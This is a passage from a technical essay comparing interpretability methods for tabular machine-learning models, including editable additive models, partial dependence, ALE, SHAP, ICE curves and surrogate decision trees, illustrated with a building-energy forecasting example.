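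Seven data scientists also tried the tool on a model of loan repayment. All seven gave it top marks for enjoyment, though they came from the software package's own online forum and already used additive models. They disagreed about what to edit. The model gave applicants with almost no debt a slightly worse score than those with a little, and five participants thought this made sense, since people with almost no debt may have little experience of borrowing. Two of the five raised the score anyway, one wanted to ask a finance expert first, and another left the trend alone and smoothed out the small bumps. One of the two who raised the score worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want".

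An edit may also fail to do what it appears to do. According to InterpretML, its function for making a curve rise steadily does not change the pairs that include the same input, so the curve can look right while the model still breaks the rule. Correlated inputs cause a similar problem. The heart attack model of Bin Tareaf and colleagues detected past attacks more often in men than in women, by 12.8 percentage points. Deleting every function that involved sex reduced the gap only to 4.3 points, because other inputs carried much of the same information. Adding an adjustment for each sex reduced it to 1.0. Setting separate decision thresholds for men and women in a black-box model worked about as well, leaving a gap of 1.1, though the edits had the advantage that an auditor could inspect them.

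### What readable models cost in accuracy

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful inputs. When she worked on predicting electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did. This is a fair point about how such projects go, but no second team cleaned the same data using a black box for comparison.

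Recent comparisons are less favourable to directly readable models than Rudin's claim, though the gaps are mostly small. *Target leakage* covers one very large dataset. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compares a black box with an additive model built from smooth curves called splines. *TabAbax* (2026) ranks 99 methods on 38 classification datasets. The table also includes the two hospital tasks from Caruana and colleagues (2015).

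| Comparison | Measure | Additive model | Black-box model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from pneumonia (Caruana and colleagues) | AUC | 0.857 | 0.849 (boosted trees) |
| Return to hospital within 30 days (Caruana and colleagues) | AUC | 0.783 | 0.784 (boosted trees) |
| Past heart attack (Bin Tareaf and colleagues) | AUC | 0.843 | 0.844 (TabICL) |
| *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* | AUC | 0.900 | 0.917 |
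| 38 datasets (*TabAbax*) | Elo rating | 1,149.5 | 1,326.5 (TabPFN-v2) |

The heart attack result is weaker evidence than it looks. Bin Tareaf and colleagues decided in advance that an AUC difference of less than 0.005 would not count, and all ten of their models, including logistic regression, fell within 0.0045 of one another, so there was almost no room for a complex model to do better on this dataset. The result does support Rudin's view that data matter more than the choice of algorithm. Two inputs that doctors usually record only after finding heart disease had inflated every model's AUC by about 0.05, over ten times the spread among the models.

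The ranking of 99 methods is the broadest test. It uses the benchmark from *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), which selected 51 datasets by hand from 1,053. Elo ratings summarise how often one method beats another, and a random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000. TabPFN-v2, a neural network pretrained to make predictions from any new tabular dataset, is rated 177 points above the EBM in the table, so it would be expected to beat the EBM on about 73% of datasets. TabPFN-v2 itself is only in the middle of the ranking. The EBM's rating in the table is for a weighted blend of many tuned versions. A single tuned version scored 1,104.5 and the default 1,043.2. These ratings are uncertain, and the 95% interval for the blend extends about 190 points below its score.

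Elo reflects how often a method wins, but not by how much. *TabPFN-3* (2026) also measures the percentage by which the best method's error on each dataset is lower than that of the method being assessed. For the blended EBM, this gap averaged 16.4%. If error means 1 minus AUC, a gap of that size would put the best method at about 0.916 on a dataset where the EBM scored 0.900. The average gap overstates how much performance is lost by choosing an EBM over any one rival, because the best method changes from dataset to dataset. TabPFN-v2 also had a gap, of 11%.

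Readable models are usually somewhat less accurate on tabular data, often by a point or two of AUC, though sometimes there is no difference. The gap may be growing as pretrained models improve. *TabTune* (2025) reports that pretrained models are 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate than boosted trees. TabArena leaves out data that change over time, the kind that maintainers worry about most.

Additive models should lose the most accuracy where three or more inputs act together. Suppose cooling adds 10 kilowatts only when it is hot, the building is full and it is a working day. No sum of functions of two inputs can reproduce that exactly. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) likewise concludes that additive models lose performance where such interactions dominate, but remain competitive on tables, particularly small ones. InterpretML allows functions of three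 inputs, but an engineer can't view one as a single flat heat map.

### Inputs that share or trade effects

A model that can be read exactly may still describe the world inaccurately. Sensors A and B, for example, always agree in the training data and together account for 4 kilowatts per degree. If each training step removes 4% of the remaining error and the steps alternate strictly between the sensors, the first step assigns 0.16 kilowatts per degree to A, the second assigns 4% of what is left to B, and so on. A ends up with 2.04 and B with 1.96. The EBM comes very close to version Q simply because the algorithm alternates between the sensors.

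Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that their curves also depend on which correlated inputs the model includes. Effects can move between inputs during training. InterpretML advises against forcing a curve to rise steadily while the model is learning, because the algorithm may compensate through a correlated input and hide the violation.

This objection is less serious for a maintainer than for a scientist. The curves correctly show that this model relies on both sensors, and so how its forecasts would change if one failed, even though they do not show which sensor matters.

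### Too many inputs, or inputs that nobody understands

The model for hospital readmission had 3,956 inputs and more than 4,000 functions. Caruana and colleagues showed only the six largest contributions for each of three patients, rather than the whole model. They argued that experts can manage a model this large because usually fewer than 100 functions matter for any one patient. But that explanation is local. A maintainer would have to sort all the functions by importance and read down the list, and a spike like the one at zero degrees could be in a curve far below where most people stop reading.

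Rudin would probably ask for a smaller model. Her preferred methods search for the model that best balances accuracy and length, with a penalty for each extra rule. This search can be computationally very hard, and an expert has to decide what counts as readable in a given field. She argues that for high-stakes decisions the extra work is worth doing to avoid a flawed model, but this argument is weaker for a building's electricity forecast.

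Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that the heat maps an EBM learns for pairs of inputs are often too irregular to interpret or check against expert knowledge. Koike's alternative restricts the effect of each pair to a simple smooth hill or dip. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as additive models without pairs and came close to those with them. If so, being able to plot a function is not enough to make it interpretable. A user study comparing additive models with SHAP has tested how well data scientists read the plots.

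A curve is also hard to interpret if nobody knows what its horizontal axis means. Engineers often transform raw data before training, which can cause this problem. *Building explainability into the components of machine-learning models* (Zewe, 2022) describes a model in a hospital's intensive care unit that predicted complications after heart surgery from inputs such as the trend in a patient's heart rate. The clinicians did not understand how the software had computed these trends and wanted to see the original readings. The researchers suggest building models from understandable inputs instead. When they did this for a model used in child welfare screening, they described the loss of accuracy as almost negligible, though Zewe gives no figure.

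### Images and text

Additive models depend on each input having a meaning of its own. In a video of a driver's face, the brightness of one pixel has no such meaning because a smile can appear anywhere in the frame, so a curve showing that pixel's effect would tell an engineer nothing. A word in a sentence means more by itself, but "not" changes the effect of whatever follows it. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought large gains in computer vision and that readability is much harder to define there. She suggests building some of it into the network, for example by having the model base its output on similar past cases, so that an engineer could see which earlier images led to a given label. That would help with one misread smile, but the company with 100 million frames would still have no curves showing how the model behaves across all of them.

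## The case for plotting how each input affects the output

A readable additive model is usually somewhat less accurate than the best model available, and this affects every forecast, even though the engineers look at the curves only now and then. The team can instead keep the most accurate model and draw the curves afterwards, by feeding it chosen inputs and recording the outputs. This works on any model the engineers can run, including one that a former colleague trained or a supplier sells, and they can draw the same curve for an old version and its replacement. But somebody has to choose the inputs, and that choice can change the curve completely.

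### Partial dependence

Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, introduced partial dependence alongside a way of training boosted trees, and pointed out that it works for any black box. A partial dependence (PD) curve shows the average output when the engineer forces one input to a given value in every record and leaves the other inputs as they were:

PD(x) = (1/n) Σ f(x, r_i)

Here f is the model, n is the number of records, and r_i stands for the other inputs in record i. To draw the curve for occupancy in the building model, an engineer would:

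1. Choose a grid of values, such as 0, 50 and 100 people, and so on up to a full building.
2. Copy all the past records and set occupancy to 0 in every copy, leaving the hour and the temperatures alone.
3. Run the model on the copies and average the forecasts, which gives the first point on the curve.
4. Do the same for each of the other grid values and join the points.

If the model is a sum of separate functions, this procedure recovers the function for occupancy exactly, apart from a vertical shift.

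Partial dependence can also distinguish versions P, Q and R of the building model, which make the same forecasts as long as sensors A and B agree. Their curves for sensor A have slopes of 4, 2 and 6 kilowatts per degree, and their curves for sensor B have slopes of 0, 2 and −2. An engineer who sees version R's downward slope for sensor B knows before a sensor fails that a high reading from B will lower the forecast.

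A more obvious plot would miss this. It would average the forecasts for past hours when sensor A actually read 25 degrees, then 26, and so on. Because sensor B rose whenever A did, this plot would have a slope of 4 for both sensors in all three versions. Friedman warned that this kind of average mixes an input's own effect with the effects of the inputs that move with it.

Friedman expected a set of partial dependence curves to give helpful clues about a model, not a full description. In one example, a model predicts the titanium content of 13,317 garnets. Gallium had very little effect on the output when zirconium was at its lowest, and more as zirconium rose. A curve for gallium alone can't show this, so Friedman plotted the two inputs together as a surface. An engineer can do the same for a few pairs of inputs that seem likely to interact, but a model with 200 inputs has 19,900 pairs,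 which is too many to inspect this way.

### Combinations that never occurred

Changing one input while keeping the others fixed can create records that make no sense. Suppose a model returns temperature sensor A's reading if it differs from sensor B's by at most 1, and A's reading plus 12 otherwise. The past data consist of four records in which the sensors agree: (1,1), (2,2), (3,3) and (4,4). The table shows the model's output for each record as the engineer changes A's reading and leaves B's as recorded.

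| Record (A, B) | A set to 1 | A set to 2 | A set to 3 | A set to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 1 | 2 | 15 | 16 |
| (2,2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 16 |
| (3,3) | 13 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| (4,4) | 13 | 14 | 3 | 4 |
| Average (partial dependence) | 7 | 5 | 6 | 10 |

The model returned 1, 2, 3 and 4 on the four real records. The PD curve starts at 7, drops to 5 and rises to 10, because six of the sixteen outputs in the table come from pairs of readings more than 1 apart. An engineer who read the curve literally would think the output falls as the temperature rises from 1 to 2, which it has never done.

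This can happen in a real model without an explicit rule about disagreement. Where there are no training data, the model's output is whatever the training algorithm happens to produce. In *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, Apley (2016) generated 200 records in which two inputs were almost equal and the correct output was x1 + x2². A decision tree with 100 end points fitted these data, but its PD curve for x1 was much too high at low values of x1, because the average included outputs from a corner of the input space with no records.

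Apley then repeated the exercise with neural networks on 50 new datasets with some noise. On many of them, the PD curves were too inaccurate to be of much use, even though the networks predicted well. In cross-validation they explained between 96.5% and 97.5% of the variation in the output, and the theoretical best was about 97.2%. A model can therefore be highly accurate on realistic records and still produce an inaccurate PD curve when its inputs are strongly correlated.

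Engineers who maintain physical systems will often have to deal with highly correlated inputs. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) lists these among the features of engineering work that explanation methods struggle with.

### Accumulated local effects

Apley's remedy is to change each record only slightly, so that it stays close to something that happened. The resulting curve shows accumulated local effects, or ALE. An engineer computes it as follows:

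1. Divide the input's range into intervals, usually with about the same number of records in each.
2. For each record in an interval, run the model twice, with the input at the interval's upper edge and then at its lower edge, and leave everything else unchanged.
3. Average the differences between the two outputs within each interval.
4. Add up these averages from left to right. Subtract a constant so that the curve averages zero over the records.

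Before the constant is subtracted, the formula is

ALE(x) = Σ_k (1/n_k) Σ_i [f(z_k, r_i) − f(z_(k−1), r_i)]

The first sum covers the intervals up to x, and the second covers the n_k records in interval k, whose edges are z_(k−1) and z_k.

For the toy model, the interval edges are at 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the record at 1 counts in the first interval. That interval holds (1,1) and (2,2), and moving sensor A from 1 to 2 raises the output by 1 for both. The second interval holds only (3,3) and the third only (4,4), and moving A from the lower edge to the upper edge again adds 1 in each. The uncentred curve is therefore 0, 1, 2, 3 at the four edges. It accurately describes how the model behaves while the sensors agree, because the method never moves them more than 1 apart.

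For the same reason, the curve does not show the jump of 12. The ALE curve for sensor B is flat at zero, which wrongly suggests that the model ignores that sensor. If sensor B sticks at 4 while A reads 1, the output is 13 instead of 1.

Partial dependence includes the model's outputs for input combinations that never occurred, while accumulated local effects (ALE) leaves out behaviour that will matter if one sensor fails. Both curves are correct about the model, since both are computed by running it. The better choice depends on which inputs the model is likely to receive.

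Drawing both the PD and ALE curves is useful because a large gap between them can indicate that the model behaves differently away from its data. A strong interaction between correlated inputs can also cause a gap. Apley works out the curves for a model that multiplies two correlated inputs, each with an average of zero. The PD curve is flat and the ALE curve is a parabola, even though the model does nothing odd in regions without data. Apley considers the choice between the curves largely academic in this case, because nobody should read one input's curve alone when the interaction is that strong.

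ALE also needs fewer model runs. It takes two per record, however many intervals there are, while partial dependence takes one per record for every grid value. Two years of hourly records come to 17,520, so a partial dependence curve with 50 grid values takes 876,000 runs and an ALE curve takes 35,040. The difference can matter when the model is large and slow.

### SHAP dependence plots, and being true to the model or to the data

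Engineers who already compute SHAP values can plot those instead. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) proposed the SHAP dependence plot, which has one dot per record. Each dot's horizontal position is the input's value, and its vertical position is the input's SHAP value. The plot does not average the dots into a line, so records with the same input value can appear at different heights. This vertical spread is a sign that the input interacts with another input.

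In a model with p inputs, the formula for the SHAP value of input j is

φ_j = Σ_W [|W|! (p − |W| − 1)! / p!] × [v(W and j) − v(W)]

Here W runs over every set of the other inputs, and v(W) is the average output when the inputs in W have their actual values. The factor in front is the share of all orderings in which exactly the inputs in W come before j. With only two sensors, the formula reduces to

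φ_A = ½ [v(A) − v(none)] + ½ [v(A and B) − v(B)]

Researchers disagree about how to fill in the inputs that are not in W. One option is to take their values from all the records, whether or not they fit the values of the inputs in W. This makes v(A) the partial dependence and gives interventional, or marginal, SHAP values. The other option is to take them only from records in which the inputs in W have the same values as in the record being explained. This gives observational, or conditional, SHAP values.

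In the toy record (1,1), the average output v(none) is 2.5 and the actual output is 1. Under the interventional rule, v(A) is 7 and v(B) is 8.5, so sensor A receives ½ (7 − 2.5) + ½ (1 − 8.5) = −1.5, and B receives 0. Under the conditional rule, v(A) and v(B) are both 1 because this is the only record in which either sensor reads 1, so each sensor receives −0.75. The next table shows the results for sensor A on all four records beside the two curves.

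| Both sensors read | Partial dependence | ALE, uncentred | SHAP, interventional | SHAP, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0 | −1.5 | −0.75 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | +0.5 | +0.25 |
| 4 | 10 | 3 | +1.5 | +0.75 |

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) gave this dispute its usual name in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. They argue that the choice of rule depends on the application, whereas earlier papers had argued that one rule was better in general. They present two cases, credit risk and biological discovery, in which different rules do better. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) likewise recommends the interventional rule for explaining a model and the conditional rule for exploring relationships in data. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice controversial.

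For most maintenance work, attributions that are true to the model seem right. Interventional SHAP values credit the two sensors with 4 and 0 kilowatts for each degree above average in version P, 2 and 2 in version Q, and 6 and −2 in version R. Conditional values credit both sensors with 2 in every version, so they would not show how version R responds to a faulty sensor. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) suggests that conditional values suit models with highly correlated inputs. That may be good advice for someone studying buildings, but not for an engineer preparing for a sensor fault.

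Being true to the model is not enough, however. In the toy example, the interventional SHAP values form a straight line and give sensor B no credit, just like ALE. The calculation uses the outputs that include the extra 12, but they enter once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and they cancel exactly because the toy rule treats both sensors alike. The SHAP values show a problem only after sensor B has stuck at 4 while A reads 1, when they are +4.5 for A and +6 for B.

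A maintainer worried about a particular fault does better to simulate it, by setting sensor B to 4 in every record and looking at the output for each one. This needs no explanation method, but someone has to think of the fault first.

### Interactions that average out

A curve can also mislead when the inputs are unrelated to each other. Suppose a model returns x1 times x2, and x2 is equally often +1 and −1. The output rises with x1 when x2 is +1 and falls just as steeply when x2 is −1. These effects cancel when averaged, so the PD and ALE curves for x1 are both flat at zero, although x1 affects every output except where x1 is zero.

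Friedman states that partial dependence fully describes an input whose effect multiplies that of the others. This example is an exception because the curve is x1 times the average of x2, which is zero, so the curve is flat. Shuffling x1 among the records would still greatly reduce accuracy, so an engineer should be suspicious of a flat curve for an input with high importance.

The simplest response is to draw one line per record instead of averaging. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues proposed this in *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013) and called each line an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. Each row of the first toy table is an ICE curve, and the PD curve is the average of these curves. If an input does not interact with any other, all its ICE curves have the same shape and differ only in height. The researchers also suggest shifting the curves to start from the same point,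 which makes differences in slope easier to see.

One example is a trial in which 156 people with depression received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. In a model of the patients' symptoms after 15 weeks, the partial dependence (PD) curve for treatment was flat, which suggests the two treatments worked equally well. But the curves for individual patients crossed. Switching treatment changed the predicted score by between −3 and +3 points, a clinically important range. The model generally predicted better results from therapy for married patients and from the drug for unmarried ones.

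An interaction seen in a plot may exist only in the model. To test for this, Goldstein and colleagues fit a model without the interaction, use it to generate 19 artificial datasets, retrain the original kind of model on each, and hide the real plot among the 19 new ones. If a viewer can pick out the real plot, the interaction is probably in the data too. They considered the real plot clearly identifiable in the depression example. A maintainer needs to know about the interaction even if it fails this test, because it will still affect the model's future outputs.

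Goldstein and colleagues also mark each record's actual value on its curve, which helps show where the model is extrapolating. In a model of wine quality, the predicted score for many low-alcohol wines fell as pH rose and then began to climb. No wines in the data lay on the climbing part, so the researchers attributed the climb to extrapolation. The same marks on the toy sensors' curves would show that the jumps to 13 and above lie away from each record's actual value of sensor A.

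Individual curves become unreadable when there are many of them, and the building data would produce 17,520. As *VINE* (2019) points out, they overlap so heavily that the interesting ones can disappear. They also don't show which input is responsible for an interaction, although colouring the curves by a second input can help if the engineer guesses the right one.

SHAP dependence plots have the same weakness. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) shows how to confirm a guess by splitting each SHAP value into a main effect and a part for each pair of inputs. In a model of mortality, this showed that an interaction with age caused most of the vertical spread in the plot for blood pressure. *SHAP for additively modeled features in a boosted trees model* (2022) proves that if an input has no interactions in a boosted-tree model, its SHAP dependence plot matches its PD curve apart from a vertical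 shift.

### One curve for each region

Regional methods look for the responsible input automatically. Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022), in *REPID*, divide the records into groups whose individual curves have similar shapes:

1. Draw the individual curve of every record for the input of interest, and shift each one so that its average height is zero.
2. Try every possible cut on each of the other inputs. For each cut, calculate how far the curves in the two groups lie from their own group's average, using squared distances added up over the grid.
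3. Keep the cut with the smallest total, then repeat the search inside each group until further cuts bring little improvement.
4. Plot a separate PD curve for each group.

If the product example has four records, two for each value of x2, and a grid of −1, 0 and 1 for x1, each curve lies a squared distance of 2 from the flat average, so the total is 8. Cutting at x2 = 0 reduces the total to 0, and the two regional curves are then straight lines, one rising and one falling. Herbinger and colleagues prove that this total depends only on interactions, so an input with a large effect of its own but no interaction will not cause a cut.

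The cuts also come with readable rules, such as "working days" and "other days". This is an advantage over *VINE*, which groups similar curves first and looks for a rule afterwards. In a simulation by Herbinger and colleagues, some groups produced by that approach still mixed curves of different shapes.

Because REPID relies on partial dependence, it also uses combinations of inputs that never occurred. On the toy sensors, it would split the data between readings of 2 and 3 on sensor B. The regional curves for sensor A would be 1, 2, 9, 16 where B is low and 13, 8, 3, 4 where B is high. These curves describe past hours poorly, but they are informative for an engineer worried about a stuck sensor because they show that the output jumps when the two sensors' readings diverge.

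Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023) extended the idea in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* with a method called GADGET. It also works with ALE curves and SHAP dependence plots, so an engineer can avoid most of the extrapolation. GADGET can look for regions that suit several inputs at once, whereas REPID may divide the data differently for each input and leave the engineer with many sets of regions to track.

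Their bicycle rental example shows why this helps. The hour affects predicted rentals differently on working days than on other days, and the single average curve represents neither well. The office building would probably need the same division. Regional plots still multiply the number of curves, and the researchers recommend filtering the inputs first when a model has many.

### Errors in the curve itself

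An engineer computes a curve from a limited number of records and from a model that would have come out slightly differently with other training data. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, work out how much each of these adds to the error. They compare the curve with the one that the true relationship would give, and divide the expected squared error at each point as follows:

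expected squared error = (model bias + estimation bias)² + model variance + estimation variance

- Model bias is the error that remains after averaging over many retrained models. A model that always underestimates demand on hot days would have it.
- Estimation bias comes from the way of computing the curve. Partial dependence has none when the engineer uses records that the model did not train on. ALE can have some even then, because its intervals have a certain width and some may be empty.
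- Model variance is how much the curve changes from one retrained model to the next.
- Estimation variance is how much the curve of one fixed model changes with the sample of records. For partial dependence, it shrinks in proportion to the number of records. For ALE, it depends on the number of records in each interval.

If an input has no interactions with other inputs, its individual curves all have the same shape. The centred PD curve then has no estimation variance, so even a few records are enough to draw it.

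Engineers disagree about whether to draw curves from the training data or from records held back from training. Held-back records are cleaner in theory, but there are fewer of them. Heiß and colleagues compared the two options on three known functions, with datasets of 1,250 and 10,000 records. They trained boosted trees (XGBoost) and an additive model with terms for pairs of inputs. For each, they trained one well-tuned version and one that they deliberately overfitted, so that it followed the noise in its training data.

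They then drew the curves in three ways. First, they trained the model on all the records and drew the curve from the same records. Second, they trained it on 80% of the records and drew the curve from the remaining 20%. Third, they used fivefold cross-validation, which trains five models, each on four fifths of the data, draws a curve for each from the remaining fifth, and averages the curves. They repeated everything 30 times with new data.

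The table shows some of the results for the function x1 + x2²/2 + x1·x2, with 1,250 records and a correlation of 0.9 between x1 and x2. Lower numbers are better.

| Curve | Measure | Training data | Held-back 20% | Cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PD of x1, tuned trees | Squared error | 0.281 | 0.301 | 0.295 |
| ALE of x1, tuned trees | Squared error | 0.016 | 0.047 | 0.032 |
| PD of x2, overfitted trees | Variance | 0.226 | 0.242 | 0.129 |
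| ALE of x2, overfitted trees | Variance | 0.101 | 0.602 | 0.099 |

Drawing curves from the training data did no noticeable harm, even with overfitted models. Drawing them from a held-back 20% of the data made the ALE curves much less reliable. The held-back set had only 250 records, or two to three for each of about 100 intervals. Cross-validation helped most with overfitted models, because averaging five curves cancels some of the differences between the models. Heiß and colleagues conclude that training data are safe and often preferable, and that cross-validation is a good alternative when a model may be overfitted.

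In the first row, bias matters much more than the choice of data. With held-back records, it accounted for 0.289 of the squared error of 0.301. With 10,000 records instead of 1,250, the error was still 0.180. The tuned additive model, which can represent this function exactly, had an error of only 0.005 to 0.009 for the same curve. The cause is probably extrapolation. The trees had hardly any records in which x1 was high and x2 was low, so their outputs there were poor, and partial dependence included those outputs in its average. More data of the same kind would fill such gaps only slowly.

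The simulations cover only a few inputs and two kinds of model. The records used for each curve came from the same distribution as the training data, and Heiß and colleagues leave cases where the distributions differ for future work. They also measure error against the true relationship, but a maintainer often wants to know what this particular model does, including its faults. For that purpose, model bias is not an error, and only estimation errors count.

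### When the data or the model changes

A PD curve depends on the records as well as the model. *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) gives the simple example of a model that returns 1 if two inputs have the same sign and 0 otherwise. For any positive value of the first input, the PD curve equals the share of records in which the second input is positive. If that share rises from 50% to 90%, that part of the curve rises from 0.5 to 0.9, even though the model is the same.

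They prove that if the model's outputs never exceed B in size, no point on the curve can move by more than 2B times the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of the other inputs. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. For a model that outputs probabilities, B is 1, so the curve can move by at most 0.2 when the distance is 0.1. The corresponding limit for ALE depends on how steep the model is, and it grows from left to right because ALE adds up changes along the curve.

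The researchers also tried to change the curves of neural networks on three datasets, first with random noise and then with a search algorithm that altered the records to change a chosen point on the curve as much as possible. The search could change the curve drastically in most cases on records of diabetes patients, but it often had little success on an artificial dataset. Partial dependence was on average more robust than the plot that averages only over records with similar values. The researchers did not run this experiment on ALE.

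They did include ALE when they changed the models. On six datasets, they added random noise to the networks' parameters one layer at a time, which damages a model severely. The PD curves changed, but in many cases the ALE curves changed significantly less. This stability is undesirable because an engineer would want a badly damaged model to produce a visibly different curve.

Retraining changes a model differently from random noise, so this result may not apply to ordinary updates. But engineers still have reason to be cautious with ALE, because it records only changes in the output. If a new version of the building model forecasts 20 kilowatts too much at every hour, its ALE curves will be identical to the old ones, while its uncentred PD curves will all be 20 kilowatts higher.

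### What a maintainer can conclude from a curve

A PD or ALE curve shows the direction, size and shape of an input's average effect on the output, for a given model and set of records. Engineers can use it to check whether the forecast rises with occupancy, or whether a drifting temperature is entering a range where the forecast changes sharply with temperature. They can also update a PD curve as new records arrive, but then a change in the data can look like a change in the model.

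A curve that looks smooth may miss features between the values at which the engineer computes it. A PD curve with grid values at −1 and +1, or an ALE curve with edges there, would miss the spike at zero degrees that the smaller building model learned from missing readings. A grid that includes every unusually common value would show the spike.

A flat average curve does not show that an input has no effect. The curves for individual records would also have to be flat, and even those cover only the input combinations that the method tried. Two versions of a model with matching ALE curves may also behave very differently when a sensor fails. Where inputs are strongly correlated, the engineer should check how many real records lie near each part of the curve, and test likely faults separately.

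An effect curve cannot establish what would happen in the building if someone changed the temperature. It also cannot show that the model's behaviour is correct, just as being able to read the pneumonia models did not show that theirs was. User studies suggest that we cannot safely assume the engineer will read the plot correctly.

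## The case for a simpler stand-in model, and the limit on short faithful explanations

An effect curve shows one input at a time, but engineers often need to see how several inputs act together. In the earlier example, cooling adds 10 kilowatts only on hot working days when the building is full. The curve for temperature would show a small average rise, and even a surface for temperature and occupancy would mix working days with weekends. A decision tree can show the whole pattern with three yes-or-no questions: is it a working day, is it above 28 degrees, and are there more than 300 people inside? If all three answers are yes, the tree gives +10 kilowatts. Otherwise it gives 0.

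A surrogate is a small, readable model that an engineer trains to imitate the deployed model's outputs. Its main attraction is that the deployed model still makes the forecasts, so the team loses no accuracy. Palar and colleagues point out that people who run engineering simulations also use "surrogate" for a fast imitation of a slow simulator, which can be as hard to read as any other model.

A surrogate can reveal patterns that a ranking of inputs misses. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many trees, to predict diabetes risk from 384 inputs. They then extracted a single tree with 31 nodes as a surrogate. For patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree predicted low risk instead of high if their records included an unrelated complaint, such as a fungal nail infection.

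A physician suggested that these patients had probably seen a doctor in the past year and may have received advice on reducing their risk. As with asthma in the pneumonia data, a hospital that relied on the prediction could withdraw help from people who needed it. None of the inputs in this branch was among the forest's 40 most influential. Abdominal pain, for example, had almost no correlation with high risk across all patients (0.008), but a negative one in this group (−0.098). The forest predicted poorly (F1 score 0.24 out of 1), but the researchers confirmed that the effect was present in both the forest and the data.

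They also extracted a tree from a forest trained on another healthcare provider's patients, and the two trees used different codes for high cholesterol. The first provider had recorded one code for 30% of patients and a second code for 2%, while the other had recorded the same codes for 18% and 19%. A maintainer would want to know this before moving a model from one site to another.

Trees are much worse at showing gradual effects. If the forecast rises by 4 kilowatts per degree over a range of 30 degrees, a tree with eight end points, or leaves, can only approximate the 120-kilowatt rise in steps of 15. A tree would need 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 leaves to give three such inputs eight steps each, whereas three curves would show the same effects. A surrogate tree therefore suits a model with sharp thresholds and strong interactions.

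### Extracting a tree by querying the model

One way to build a surrogate is to train a tree on past records, with the model's outputs in place of the correct answers. But each split leaves fewer records in each branch. Two years of hourly data contain 17,520 records, and after ten successive even splits only about 17 remain in each branch. Because the model can supply an output for any input, an algorithm can generate as many new records as it needs.

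Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996), introduced a method of this kind called TREPAN. It works on any model that sorts inputs into classes:

1. Label the training records with the model's outputs, and start with a tree that has a single leaf.
2. Pick the leaf with the highest value of reach × (1 − fidelity). Reach is the share of all inputs that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree and the model agree.
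3. Invent new inputs that satisfy every condition on the path to that leaf, and run the model on them. Continue until there are at least 1,000 inputs to work with.
4. Find the question that best separates the classes. It can take the form "do at least two of these three conditions hold?", which would otherwise need several questions.
5. Split the leaf and return to step 2. Leave a new leaf alone if the model almost certainly gives the same class to nearly everything that reaches it. Stop when the tree reaches a size limit, which was 15 questions in the experiments.

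The researchers tested TREPAN on neural networks for four tasks. The table compares its trees with those that C4.5, a standard algorithm, learned directly from the data.

| Task | Network's accuracy | C4.5 tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
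| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The extracted trees were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on all four tasks, though the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. The protein tree used 10 questions, compared with 155 for C4.5, but its questions were more complicated. On promoters, the extracted tree's prediction differed from the network's on one input in seven.

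TREPAN draws each value in a generated input separately, so sensors A and B would often disagree, the same problem as with partial dependence. The tree may use some of its few questions on situations that never occurred, but it may also show what happens when a sensor fails. Bastani and colleagues instead fit a set of bell-shaped clusters to the training data and draw new inputs from those, which makes the inputs more realistic. Their trees had higher fidelity than those of CART, another standard algorithm, in all 12 further comparisons, though some gains were small.

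They also prove that, as the number of invented inputs grows, the extracted tree converges to the one the same procedure would build with unlimited inputs. This guarantees that the tree is stable but not that it is faithful, because even a 31-node tree built with unlimited inputs might be a poor copy of the forest.

In practice the trees were only fairly stable. The researchers extracted ten trees from the diabetes forest and compared them in pairs. 52% of the nodes matched with 2,000 invented inputs per node, and 67% matched with 20,000. So even with 20,000 inputs, about a third of a tree could change when the forest had not. A maintainer comparing trees from an old and a new version should extract several from each, or train a surrogate on the difference between the versions.

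A *probably approximately correct* (PAC) guarantee of fidelity states that, with a chosen high probability, the surrogate disagrees with the model on less than a chosen fraction of inputs. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) uses this theory to estimate how many labelled inputs and how large a tree the extraction needs. In the simplest version, an engineer tests a finished tree on 3,000 fresh random inputs. If it agrees with the model on all of them, the engineer can be 95% confident that the two disagree on fewer than one input in 1,000. This holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the 3,000, so a heatwave or a failed sensor would invalidate it.

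### Trading fidelity against length

A set of if-then rules is an alternative to a tree. *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) arranges the rules in two levels. The outer conditions divide the inputs into groups, such as working days and other days, and the inner rules describe the model's outputs within each group.

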